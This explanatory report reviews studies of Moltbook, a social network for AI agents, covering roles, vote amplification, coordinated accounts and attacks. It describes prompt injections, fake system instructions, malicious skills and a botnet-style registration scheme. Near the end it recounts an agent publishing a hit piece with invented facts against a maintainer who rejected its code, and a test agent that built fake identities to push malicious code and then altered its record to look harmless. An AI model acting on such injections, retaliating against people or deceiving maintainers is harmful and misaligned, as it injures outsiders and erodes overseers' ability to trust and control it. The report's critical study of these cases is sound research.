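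Leading positions didn't last. The researchers ranked agents each day by PageRank, which gives an agent a high score when other high-scoring agents comment on it. They counted every agent above the largest gap in the ranking as a leader. There were always fewer than ten leaders, and they changed from day to day. The method almost guarantees a low number, because the largest gap in a heavy-tailed ranking is nearly always close to the top. The turnover is better evidence, although the data cover less than two weeks.

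The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, but only one received recommendations of accounts or posts that existed, and those recommendations differed from one another.

Most agents also left too soon to build a reputation. In Zerhoudi's data, 92.7% of agents with at least five actions did nothing in the last two days covered. That figure overstates the losses, since an agent that posts every three days could count as gone. But in De Marzo's longer record, the number of agents active each week also fell, from a peak near 124,000 during the launch to less than a tenth of that.

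### A few agents that spoke for all

The role of spokesperson makes sense only in a group. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) looked for spokespeople in posts from 19 April to 3 May 2026. They counted a post as a strong identity claim if it spoke for AI agents as a group and did at least two of three other things: described a shared situation, set agents apart from others such as humans or AI companies, or said what agents were owed or what threatened them.

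A language model checked 1,362 posts, most of them about news events, and found 78 claims made on behalf of agents in general. These came from 26 of the 227 authors. Two authors wrote 44% of them, and five wrote 62%. Many agents wrote about their own memory or identity, but very few made claims for agents as a group.

It is unclear whether news about law and regulation made agents more likely to speak as a group. Posts about this news contained a strong claim 11.9% of the time, compared with 3.0% for posts that weren't about news. But one author wrote 46% of the claims about legal news, and the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for repeated posts by the same authors (p = 0.21).

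Cha and Kim compare the prolific authors to "frame entrepreneurs", a sociological term for the few activists who present an event as a whole group's concern. They acknowledge that an owner's prompt or a model's training could produce the same pattern. The number of claims is uncertain, because a second model confirmed only 19 of the 50 it rechecked. Strong claims didn't attract extra comments, so there is little sign that these spokespersons had a following.

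### Learned on the site or set by the owner?

Some roles were clearly set in advance. Price and colleagues found a tight cluster of 14 accounts promoting a cryptocurrency called Nano, with names such as XNO_Advocate_Bot. An account gets its name at registration, before it interacts with anyone.

Where agents' names don't indicate a role, researchers have compared their public bios with their behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a forum matching their bio's topic. This is weak evidence about the effect of persona files, which outsiders can't see, because most bios are short taglines, often some variation on "AI assistant", and every posting example in Moltbook's instructions used the forum called general.

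*MoltNet* reports that agents' posts became less similar to their bios over time. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. But the median similarity between randomly matched bios and posts was 0.491, so the agents' posts hardly resembled their bios even on the first day, and the decline is weak evidence that the community was reshaping its members.

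Comparing an agent with its own past is more informative. For agents with at least ten posts, the *Socialization* study compared the first half of each agent's posts with the second. Most agents changed only modestly, and they didn't move in a common direction or toward the site's average. The most active agents changed least, partly because an average over many posts fluctuates less.

This suggests that most roles came from the persona file, the model or a script. Agents can take on a role through experience, as they did in the simulation where researchers swapped their histories. But few of Moltbook's agents stayed long enough to build up much history.

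### Shared styles, rewards and complaints

*MoltNet* looked for community styles in 189 forums with at least 100 posts each. It grouped each forum's posts by similarity, and a language model judged whether ten typical posts from each group followed a clear convention. The model found a convention in at least one group in 130 of the forums (69%).

This shows that many forums had recurring kinds of post, but not that newcomers learned them. A forum full of token commands passes easily because the protocol fixes the format, and a single account that reposts a template can create a group of similar posts. Also, 85.6% of agents used only one forum, so forums could differ because different agents chose them, the explanation *Attraction, Not Adaptation* favours.

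To test whether agents respond to upvotes, the researchers also calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. The share was about 60% for agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% around the middle of the karma ranking. They interpret this as strong sensitivity to rewards.

Chance could explain much of the difference. If an agent's most upvoted post falls at a random position among its n posts, the share that comes afterwards averages

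(n − 1) / 2n

The share expected by chance is 33% for an agent with three posts, the median in Ayan's data, and approaches 50% for an agent with hundreds. Agents with more posts would therefore have a higher share even if they ignored upvotes. The 60% is still above chance, but posts from the site's first days may simply have collected the most votes.

The evidence that agents enforced norms comes from the token wave. *MoltNet* reports 886 distinct posts that discussed the token commands in forums not meant for crypto. Of these, 305 were complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs". Some of the complaints came from forums that the commands had never reached.

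Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that agents enforced community norms. In their data, 99.1% of posts had no downvotes, and there were 0.6% as many downvotes as upvotes. On Reddit, downvotes are typically 10 to 20% of all votes. Both findings can be right, because agents sometimes complained about token posts in their own posts but hardly ever downvoted, which was the only penalty they had.

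The site's operators could impose rules directly, but the effect is hard to measure. After they restricted new agents on 8 February, the average number of posts and comments on an agent's first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall to the new limits, but the token wave probably explains much of it. The wave peaked a day after the restrictions and brought in tens of thousands of accounts with little reason to comment. The limits allowed a combined 23 posts and comments, well above the new average of 4.0, and agents averaged 3.6 posts despite a supposed maximum of three.

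### Warnings about risky instructions

Manik and Wang (2026) searched 39,026 Moltbook posts for a norm against following dangerous instructions, which would matter more than a norm against spam. According to a summary by Zerhoudi and colleagues, about 18% of the posts contained language urging readers to do something, and toxic replies were rare. *MoltNet* adds that posts with such language were significantly more likely than others to draw replies warning against unsafe behaviour. *Got a Secret?* (2026), a study of privacy in groups of agents, describes agents' pushback against risky instructions as inconsistent.

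These warnings are encouraging, but they may not be a community norm. Developers train models to warn people about dangerous actions, so an agent might object on its first day on Moltbook, as the same model would in a private chat. To check, researchers could show the same posts to the same models outside Moltbook and compare how often they object. They could also test whether agents warn others more often after reading warnings themselves. Neither test would show whether a warning stopped anyone from following the instruction.

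### Did contact change the agents?

The *Socialization* study tested this directly in two ways. For the first test, the researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the popular posts and further from the unpopular ones:

net progress = change in distance from unpopular posts − change in distance from popular posts

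For example, an agent that moves 0.04 further from its unpopular posts and 0.05 closer to its popular ones has a net progress of 0.04 − (−0.05) = 0.09. The results centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

The second test measured whether an agent's posts became more similar to a post after the agent commented on it. The researchers compared that post with about 20 of the agent's own posts from before the comment and 20 from after it. On average, the later posts were no more similar to it than the earlier ones, and the results largely overlapped with those for random posts from the same day.

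Both tests could miss real learning. In the first, popular and unpopular posts may have differed mostly by luck, because many posts received few votes or none. Averaging could also hide a small group of agents that did respond. The second test needs about 40 posts from an agent in under two weeks, but the average agent wrote only seven or eight. Some of the unusually busy accounts it covers may have been simple scripts that couldn't learn.

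### How both findings could hold

*MoltNet*'s finding about upvotes is compatible with the *Socialization* study's null result, because an agent can post more after a success without changing what it writes about. A forum can also have a recognisable style because of who posts there, even if none of its members change.

Agents might also adapt only briefly. A model that has just read a forum's recent posts will tend to continue in their style, but the effect ends with the session unless the agent records it in its notes. Such an agent could fit in wherever it goes and still show no lasting change over its next 20 posts. *MoltNet* found that about 13.7% of comments under hostile posts were hostile too, compared with 3.6% under other posts. This is consistent with brief adaptation, but the same few accounts may also have been drawn to hostile threads.

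*Got a Secret?* points out that in controlled experiments, groups of language models readily develop shared conventions by interacting, and that a committed minority can later change them. The models can therefore converge, but they may have had too little opportunity on Moltbook, because agents rarely exchanged comments with the same partner more than once and nothing required them to agree.

*MoltNet*'s data could help separate these explanations, because about 21,000 of its agents were active in more than one forum. If an agent changes style whenever it changes forum, it is probably copying what it has just read. If it writes the same way everywhere, its style more likely comes from its owner or model. The best sign of learning would be an agent that gradually picks up a habit in one forum and then takes it to another where nobody else has it.

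## How did posts and ideas get amplified?

An agent can pick up an idea only from posts it reads, and no agent on Moltbook could read more than a small share of the posts. Votes and feeds affected which posts agents saw, and replies could keep an idea going within a thread. People could also spread an idea beyond the site through screenshots, news stories and crypto trading, and in the best-known cases this mattered most.

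### Votes and feeds

Agents can sort Moltbook's feed by hot, new, top or rising, according to *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*. This could create a loop in which an upvote moves a post up the hot list, more agents read it, and some of them upvote it or comment. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) suggests that such a loop explains why a few posts got so many of the comments. In an experiment on a site used by people, one added upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely.

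The evidence for a strong feedback loop on Moltbook is mixed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that upvotes barely correlated with the content of posts (0.063) but correlated more with the number of comments (0.317), which they interpret as an effect of visibility. However, the correlation with comments accounts for only about 10% of the variation in upvotes. Agents also voted very little. The site's files included an instruction to upvote good posts, but agents mostly ignored it until it became a step in the checklist.

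Most agents also seem to have found one another through new posts. Li found that when an agent first commented on another's post, the post had fewer than ten upvotes in 85.9% of cases and between 100 and 999 in only 0.5%. First comments typically arrived within a minute, which means many agents commented before votes could have had much effect on the ranking.

Posts on subjects suggested by Moltbook's own instructions averaged 38.2 upvotes, compared with 7.7 for other posts. Li thinks agents may have found these subjects more engaging. Timing could also explain some of the gap, because posts about "my human", one of the suggested subjects, were far more common in the first days and so had longer to collect votes.

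### How unequal was the attention?

In *Toward AI Agent Behavior Research*, Wang, Luo and Bai (2026) analysed 70,033 posts from the site's first days. The top 10% of posts received 96.64% of the 1.71 million upvotes. The Gini coefficient was 0.982, on a scale where 0 means every post gets the same number of upvotes and a value close to 1 means one post gets nearly all of them. The researchers suggest that agents judge posts by similar criteria and so independently choose the same ones, while people's tastes differ more.

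Price and colleagues compare Moltbook's Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes with coefficients of 0.20 to 0.60 in human social and economic systems, but attention on human social media is much more unequal than that. In *Attention Inequality in Social Media* (2016), the top 20% of Twitter users in the sample received 93% of retweets, which isn't very different from the 98.8% of upvotes received by the top 20% of Moltbook accounts. Moltbook is unusual at the very top, where 1% of accounts received 97.0% of upvotes. Leaving out 16 accounts lowered the Gini coefficient to 0.837.

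Some of the largest scores were probably fake. An agent named CircuitDreamer published working code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system. The code sent 50 vote requests at once, so several could get through before the site registered the first. The highest-scoring post in Zhang and colleagues' data, titled "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 points, or about 27 for each of the 27,269 agents they studied. Registered accounts that never posted could have supplied some of these votes. But no post in Zerhoudi and colleagues' later data has more than 7,858 upvotes, which suggests the site's operators removed most of the fake votes.

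Two posts with as many upvotes each as "NUCLEAR WAR" would have a combined total equal to 85% of all the upvotes in the study by Wang, Luo and Bai. A few people exploiting the flaw could therefore have produced much of the 96.64% figure, which makes it poor evidence that agents share a taste.

Comments are spread less unequally than upvotes, at least after spam is removed. In *No Human's Land* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues, much the same team, removed 2,363 suspected spam agents, which had written 84.7% of the comments. The top 10% of the remaining posts received 43.4% of comments before the shutdown in early February and 54.6% afterwards.

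The team also compared how unequally users received comments and replies on the two sites. Inequality grew faster on Moltbook, which had a Gini coefficient of 0.77 after ten days, compared with 0.64 for Reddit at the same age. Reddit's coefficient rose to 0.74 after a month and 0.90 after five years, well above Moltbook's ten-day figure.

Agents on Moltbook that had more connections were more likely to gain new ones, but less than proportionally. The chance of gaining a connection grew with roughly the 0.8 power of the number an agent already had, so an agent with 100 times as many connections was about 40 times as likely to gain another. Reddit showed much the same pattern. The similarity suggests that a forum's design may matter more than whether its users are people or agents.

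### Did agents favour harmful posts?

Zhang and colleagues report that posts containing attacks, such as prompt injections or attempts to manipulate other agents, received six times the engagement of normal posts, with an average score of 309.3 compared with 51.3. One such post, "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", encouraged agents to break their safety guidelines and had 719,000 points. The researchers conclude that the site's ranking amplified such content.

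The sixfold difference depends heavily on a few posts. The four highest-scoring posts on the site had 2.77 million points together, and the researchers classify all four as social engineering. They detected 15,915 attacks in posts and comments combined. Even if all of these were posts, the top four would account for about 56% of the attack posts' points. Three of the four came from accounts that Li connects to a mass-commenting operation, and whoever ran those accounts could have inflated the votes too.

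Attack posts averaged 8.0 comments and normal posts 3.8. This difference is smaller and more believable than the gap in scores, although half of all comments were exact copies of templates. In their responses to attack posts, agents treated the post as an interesting philosophical question 17.0% of the time, warned against it or reported it 7.5% of the time, and went along with it 4.9% of the time. If the hot list takes comments into account, a warning may help an attack post reach more agents.

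### Would personal recommendations work for agents?

Many sites for people choose what to show each user based on what that user did before. In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) tested whether such methods work for agents. They trained nine methods on nine weeks of Moltbook records, then had each method predict which new forums an agent would post or comment in during the tenth week. They didn't change what any agent saw.

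The table shows how often at least one of a method's top ten suggestions was correct. In the last column, the methods gave more weight to forums where an agent's contributions had earned more karma.

| Method | Counting activity only | Weighted by karma |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest the most popular forums | 4.4% | 9.4% |
| Suggest forums that share members with the agent's forums | 4.5% | 10.1% |
| Suggest forums used by similar agents | 2.9% | 4.1% |
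| Learn a profile of each agent | 2.9% | 3.1% |

Suggesting popular forums to every agent worked about as well as the best methods. Learning a profile of each agent worked less well, even for agents with at least 100 recorded actions. Suggestions based on agents' public bios succeeded only 0.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that agents have weaker preferences than people, possibly because many run on the same models and keep limited memories between sessions.

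The test may underestimate those preferences, because it excluded forums that an agent had already used. An agent that returns to one forum every day has a clear preference, but the test doesn't count correct predictions of those returns. The benefit of karma may come partly from the token commands, which made some forums look busy but earned few votes.

If the finding holds for live feeds, a personalised feed for agents would have little besides popularity to base its recommendations on. It could therefore push most agents toward the same few forums, though only an experiment with a real feed could show this.

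### How long did ideas last inside threads?

Li measured how quickly threads changed as replies accumulated, using a half-life, the number of reply levels over which a quantity falls by half. If the half-life is h, the share left after d levels is

2^(−d/h)

Li found a half-life of 0.58 levels for threads started by accounts with irregular timing, which Li considers human-influenced, and 0.72 levels for threads started by accounts with regular timing. At those rates, the share left after two levels would be about 9% for the irregular accounts' threads and about 15% for the regular accounts' threads.

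Li fitted the curves to the number of words, so the 9% and 15% don't measure how much of a theme survives two levels of replies. They apply only to the part of the length above a minimum. The curves also fit the published averages poorly. The table compares those averages with curves that have Li's half-lives and match the first and last averages.

| | Post | Comment on the post | Reply to the comment |
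|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular accounts: average words | 119 | 65 | 16 |
| Curve with a half-life of 0.58 | 119 | 40 | 16 |
| Regular accounts: average words | 67 | 68 | 38 |
| Curve with a half-life of 0.72 | 67 | 46 | 38 |

In threads started by regular accounts, first-level comments were as long as the posts, so there was no decay yet. Li interprets the half-lives as a forgetting mechanism in AI dialogue, but replies on any forum tend to be shorter than posts, even when they stay on topic.

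Few threads went deep enough to tell. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments were directly on posts, and the analysis used only the 267 threads that reached the second level. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, 11.1% of comments replied to a comment made directly on a post, and only 0.09%, or about 310 comments, were deeper.

Li's keyword searches are better evidence about themes. For the six viral themes, including consciousness and the lobster religion, an average of 91% of matches were in posts and the rest in comments, although posts made up only a third of the data. Posts are longer and so more likely to contain a keyword, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Themes on Moltbook evidently spread much more through new posts than through long conversations.

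Advertising was also less common in deeper replies. Strong promotional language appeared in 21.8% of posts and 27.8% of comments on posts, but only 7.2% of replies to those comments. Promoters may have stayed near the top of threads, where more agents would see their advertising.

### Infinite Backrooms and Truth Terminal

The best-known idea to spread from conversations between AIs predates Moltbook by almost two years. In March 2024 Andy Ayrey, a digital artist in New Zealand, connected two copies of Claude 3 Opus and published their conversations on a website, Infinite Backrooms. He asked them to explore their curiosity through an imaginary command line, a text window for giving a computer instructions. Ayrey said that nobody intervened once a conversation was running and that it could go on endlessly.

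The two copies invented a joke religion based on Goatse, an obscene image from the early internet. Ayrey then wrote a mock-academic paper about it with Claude. He also trained a version of Meta's Llama model on text that included his conversations with Claude, and in June 2024 he gave the model an account on X called Truth Terminal. The bot posted about the religion for months and gained a following. In July the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin after exchanging posts with it.

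On 10 October 2024, an anonymous stranger created a crypto token named after the religion, Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. People told the bot about it on X, and the bot endorsed it. Within two weeks GOAT had a market value of hundreds of millions of dollars, and in November it briefly passed $1 billion. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, so the holders could not all have sold at that price.

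The models and the people contributed different things.

| Step | The models' part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite Backrooms | Wrote the conversations, including the religion | Ayrey wrote the starting instructions and published the results |
| Training Truth Terminal | Had written much of the text | Ayrey chose the text and trained the model |
| Posts on X | Truth Terminal wrote them | Ayrey approved them |
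| GOAT | Truth Terminal endorsed it | A stranger created it, Ayrey let the endorsements through, and traders bought it |

Ayrey chose which posts to approve, so it is hard to know how the bot would have behaved alone. His choices could make the account look more focused or funnier than the model was. But he has described the bot as writing its own posts, and its focus on the religion was a predictable result of its training.

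People did most of the amplifying. The conversation between the two Claudes produced the idea, but it would probably have remained an odd page on a website if Ayrey had not built a bot around it. The bot repeated the idea until strangers recognised it, and human traders set the token's price. Truth Terminal also reached more people when a famous investor responded to it, much as older Twitter bots did when influential people passed on their messages.

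### The MOLT token

Moltbook had a similar token, MOLT, which was a memecoin (a crypto token whose price depends mostly on a joke or trend). Its price rose by about 1,800% during the site's first days, but what agents posted had even less to do with this rise. Li attributes it to excitement about machine sentience, and news reports also linked it to Andreessen following Moltbook's account on X.

Only 35 of the 137,485 posts that Zhang and colleagues studied explicitly discussed the MOLT token. Posts on crypto in general also scored lower than other posts, although a few enormous scores distort that comparison. A bot with a large human following promoted GOAT, but MOLT had no equivalent. MOLT's buyers were mostly responding to news about Moltbook, so nearly all of the effect came from people.

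### Screenshots

A screenshot can reach a large audience even if few agents saw the original post. It also separates the post from its thread and its author's other posts, which makes a joke or an advertisement harder to recognise. As screenshots of Moltbook spread, Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was similarly amazed and compared it to the start of an AI takeoff in science fiction.

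People shared Moltbook's most alarming posts, which were not typical of the site. Zhang and colleagues classified 9.92% of posts as favourable to humans and 0.47% as hostile to them. The second figure is probably too low, since another dataset contains more than 4,500 hostile posts from the agent Hackerclaw alone. Even so, anyone who saw only screenshots would have had a very misleading picture of the site.

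Some viral screenshots showed posts that had never existed on Moltbook, so all of their reach came from people. Votes may have helped real posts spread at first, because human visitors could also see the site's top-ranked posts. Someone who inflated a post's score could therefore have made a journalist more likely to see it.

The attention also changed Moltbook itself. Zhang and colleagues date the sharp rise in the number of agents to 30 January, when mainstream attention arrived. Within 48 hours, the average sentiment of posts fell from 0.62 to about 0.10 on their scale. They compare this to early internet forums where a flood of newcomers overwhelmed the existing community. People who had read about strange posts were now sending their own agents, whose posts filled the feeds that the earlier agents were reading.

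## Did agents coordinate, and whom did it harm?

Accounts coordinate when their actions fit together for some reason other than chance. On an open forum, one owner may run many accounts, agents with different owners may follow the same published instructions, or agents may agree on a plan and carry it out. To an observer, all three can look like many accounts doing the same thing at about the same time. The cause matters because a site can ban an owner or change its instructions, and only an agreement would show that agents can organise themselves.

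### One owner with many accounts

Most of the good evidence is about owners with several accounts. Li found that four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those in the data up to 5 February. The same four accounts wrote 28% of the comments in a different archive, used by Zhang and colleagues, that covers almost the same period.

Li believes that one person ran all four accounts, mainly because of their timing. On the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. That alone isn't conclusive, because unrelated scripts that monitor new posts could also comment seconds apart. But 99.8% of the four accounts' comments with a readable date came on a single day, 5 February, and four separate owners would be unlikely to choose the same day. Three of the accounts had also written posts with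 similar titles ("Awakening to Autonomy", "Awakening Code" and "Path to Autonomy"), each with more than 580,000 points. However, the accounts' comments varied more in meaning than those of other busy commenters, which Li acknowledges could mean several operators or one using varied prompts.

Moltbook's rules allowed each agent 100 comments a day, or 400 for the four accounts combined. They wrote at least 118,199 on 5 February, almost 300 times as many, so the site was evidently not enforcing the limit on them.

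According to Li, the four accounts' share of comments then fell from 32.1% to 0.5%. Li credits "platform intervention" in the abstract but doesn't describe any in the paper, and a change in how Li collected comments may explain part of the fall. Until 5 February, Li tried to collect every comment, but afterwards favoured posts with many comments, whereas the four accounts had mostly targeted new posts with few upvotes. The *Socialization* study counted 166,624 comments by EnronEnjoyer up to 8 February, compared with 46,074 in Li's data. Either the account kept commenting after 5 February or Li's data missed most of its comments. The operation may well have stopped, but these figures don't show when or why.

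Two spam campaigns are easier to interpret. *When Agents Talk* traces 7,179 posts on 31 January to two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, and concludes that one operator probably controlled both. The first campaign, with the slogan "No more humans", began with a test post early in the morning. That afternoon, 4,999 copies appeared within one minute. The second consisted of 1,884 friendly greetings containing fake system instructions that told agents to upvote and follow. If the study classified all 7,179 posts as harmful, they made up about 17% of the harmful posts it found over 17 days.

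Zhang and colleagues searched more broadly for accounts with a common owner. They looked for four signals, each of which can have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Found | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Different accounts post identical text | 4,300 texts, posted 20,211 times | A protocol or template fixes the wording |
| Two accounts are active at the same times | 160 pairs | Their timers fire at the same minutes |
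| Names differ only by a number | 301 groups | Several owners chose the same common name |
| An account comments on its own posts | 1,183 accounts | It is answering other agents' comments |

To compare the times at which two accounts were active, the researchers divided the day into ten-minute periods and calculated

overlap = periods when both accounts were active / periods when at least one was active

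VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness had the highest overlap, with both active in 61 of 64 periods (95%). Names can be even stronger evidence. One group had 141 accounts called coalition_node_ followed by a number, and it is very unlikely that 141 strangers chose that name. Li's similar search put 125 accounts in a group named after GPT, but many owners could have chosen that name independently.

In total, 3,734 agents (13.7%) showed at least one signal. One of the signals, commenting on one's own posts, is ordinary forum behaviour and weak evidence of who owns an account. Without it, the total could be as low as 2,551 agents (9.4%). The true share of agents with a common owner could still be higher, because the search would miss an owner who varied the names, wording and timing.

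### Agents that followed the same instructions

Zhang and colleagues describe 2,411 identical posts from 136 accounts as the largest coordinated operation in their data. The posts were commands for claiming the CLAW token, and the MBC-20 protocol fixes the wording of such commands, so 136 unrelated owners who each told an agent to claim CLAW would have produced the same posts. Some of this activity probably did come from owners with many accounts, since the accounts that posted most about crypto also belonged to groups that showed other signs of coordination.

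About two thirds of all agents that posted on Moltbook took part in the token wave, the largest activity they had in common. It required no cooperation. The accounts posted the same text but competed with one another, because each token had a fixed supply and every successful claim left less for everyone else.

Shared skills can have a similar effect, because an agent keeps a skill's instructions and follows them later. The best-documented example is Moltbook's own skill, which nearly every agent needed in order to use the site. When the operators shortened the checklist that the skill pointed to, daily posts fell by half.

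Other skills spread through posts, and some were malicious. *When Agents Talk* describes posts that offered new abilities to any agent willing to install a file from an unknown server. An agent that installed one could keep following the file author's instructions in later sessions, long after the post had disappeared from the feed. The study counted the offers but not the installations, so it can't show whether many agents installed any malicious skill. Agents did discuss malicious skills and whether to trust other people's code, which was the third most common subject among posts with more than 50 comments.

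### Did agents agree on anything?

To show that agents had organised something themselves, researchers would need a record of agents with different owners agreeing on a plan and then carrying it out. Li, Zhang and colleagues, and *When Agents Talk* document no such case on Moltbook. Agents there announced governments, strikes and private languages, but one agent can make such an announcement alone.

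Some invitations to cooperate were attacks. One post invited agents to help build a "Hospital Gateway", but any agent that joined let a stranger's server run commands on its owner's computer. Another post explained how to become a citizen of "MoltGov". According to *When Agents Talk*, the registration software stole keys and added the computer to a botnet, a network of machines under an attacker's control. A keyword search for signs of agent government could easily have counted the MoltGov post as evidence that agents were forming one.

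In the closest thing to a real agreement, one agent apparently paid another for a product review, which Scott Alexander found. It involved two accounts and one simple task, and nobody has confirmed that the agents acted without their owners.

Agents could have planned something in private messages or on another site, where these researchers couldn't see it. Agents can also work together, as they did in the AI Village, where they divided up projects and checked one another's work. But those agents had a shared chat and staff who gave them a common goal. Moltbook's agents had neither, and few exchanged more than one comment with the same partner.

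### What counted as an attack?

Zhang and colleagues counted 15,915 attacks in posts and comments. They classified 61.5% as API injection, 31.9% as social engineering (persuading or deceiving the target) and 3.7% as prompt injection. From this they conclude that the most effective attacks on agents are social rather than technical.

The categories are too loose to support that conclusion. The researchers searched for text patterns, so they counted wording that resembled an attack, whatever its author intended. Their main example of social engineering is the "Awakening Code" essay, which encouraged agents to break their safety guidelines. Their example of prompt injection is CircuitDreamer's post about the flaw in Moltbook's voting system. The post contained code that others could misuse, but it wasn't written to make agents treat it as an instruction. They give examples for the main types,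 but none of these illustrates API injection, the largest category.

Prompt injection was probably much more common than its 3.7% share (about 590 cases) suggests. In a separate search of the same data, the researchers found 5,105 matches for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". Counting all of them would make prompt injection about as common as social engineering, which had roughly 5,080 cases. Some of the matches were probably warnings that quoted the phrases, but Hackerclaw's campaign of fake greetings alone contained 1,884 injections during the same period, more than three times the 590 cases.

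*When Agents Talk* used a narrower definition. A language model labelled 3,378 posts malicious, or 1.48% of the total, and a security specialist then reviewed them. The largest group was a trading scam with about 200 posts, written by two accounts. A smaller group of about 112 posts linked to crypto scams and came from 112 different accounts. The posts alone don't show whether this was many separate scammers, one owner with many accounts, or agents that had picked up the scam and passed it on.

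Neither study measured how many attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues looked at replies and found that 4.9% went along with the attack. But an agent can write that it is breaking free of its guidelines without changing its behavior, and an agent that has sent its key to a thief may not post anything. *When Agents Talk* explicitly does not cover whether any agent or computer was compromised.

One post on Moltbook contained a hidden instruction for agents to reply with the word "PINEAPPLE" and their username. An agent that did so without being openly asked had probably obeyed the hidden text. A researcher could use a harmless instruction like this to measure a success rate by comparing the number of such replies with the number of agents that read the post. Zhang and colleagues mention the post but don't report how many agents replied this way.

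### Secrets that agents posted themselves

There is better evidence that agents exposed their owners' secrets. Brach and colleagues found API keys, passwords and seed phrases in public posts and comments. A seed phrase is a list of words that restores a crypto wallet, so anyone who reads it can take the money. Zhang and colleagues found 572 pieces of text that looked like API keys, from 101 agents.

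Some of these keys may have been examples, fakes or expired, and neither study shows that anyone used them. It is also unclear why the agents posted them. An attacker may have asked for them, or an agent may have pasted in its settings while describing a technical problem. Zhang and colleagues found 25,376 possible leaks of all kinds, but 8,118 came from one account, and the total includes items that are often harmless, such as file paths and references to SOUL.md. The flaw in Moltbook's database exposed far more keys than the agents did.

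### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

The best-documented harm to an outsider happened on GitHub. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. Coding agents had been sending the project many poor contributions, so it required a human who understood the changes to be involved in any new code, as Shambaugh explains in a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026).

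In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the library slightly faster. According to Willison (2026), Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the post accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy. The post was about 1,100 words long and included invented facts. The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

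In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh uses GitHub's records to reconstruct the agent's activity and assess how independently it acted. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence of autonomy. Such long activity makes it unlikely that a person was typing everything, but the owner could have sent the agent an instruction at any time.

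The owner later came forward anonymously, and The Shamblog quotes the explanation. The owner had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the owner usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported negative reactions, the owner told it to "act more professional", but kept it running for six days after the attack.

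The agent's persona file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. The file also included the line "Don't be an asshole" and had no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the owner didn't know when the line about not backing down had appeared. The agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on, so other agents' posts might have influenced its edits, but nobody can check this without earlier versions of the file.

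Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His ranking seems right, but the 75% depends partly on the account of an anonymous person with an obvious reason to play down their role.

An experiment on Moltbook supports the idea that the persona file mattered. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 OpenClaw agents for a week, changing the persona file, the model or the operating rules. They counted phrases of disagreement, including words such as "but" and "however", and divided the count by the number of sentences. The rate was 32.7% for an agent with an argumentative persona and 10.8% for one with the default file on the same model. When the researchers changed the model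 instead, rates ranged from 13.6% to 20.2%.

Each setting had only one agent, and the prompt that woke the agents with custom personas told them to follow those personas, which probably strengthened the effect. The experiment also measured disagreement, which is much milder than publishing an attack on someone. The researchers cite Shambaugh's case as a documented example of an agent changing its own personality, but he treats this as one of two likely explanations, the other being that the owner wrote the combative lines.

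Whoever wrote them, Shambaugh had never agreed to deal with this agent and couldn't find out whose it was. The owner had also switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh recognised it as an OpenClaw agent and published his side quickly, but he doubts most people would be as prepared. In its coverage, the technology site Ars Technica printed quotes that its reporter had generated with AI and attributed to Shambaugh. The reporter later apologised.

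### Fake accounts in a UK government test

A single agent can also look like several people acting together. This happened by accident in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were off.

In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All 19 failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes.

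In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity, Scientific American reports. The maintainer rejected the code.

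To the maintainer, the fake identities would have looked like several people who wanted the same change. On Moltbook, researchers use names and timing to infer that one owner is behind many accounts. Here the agent created the accounts itself, and a maintainer who sees only a few messages has much less evidence to work from.

AISI ran the agent, so there is much less doubt about who was acting than in Shambaugh's case. But the agent was working on a hacking task with safeguards off, so the 10 runs out of 122 are a poor guide to how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

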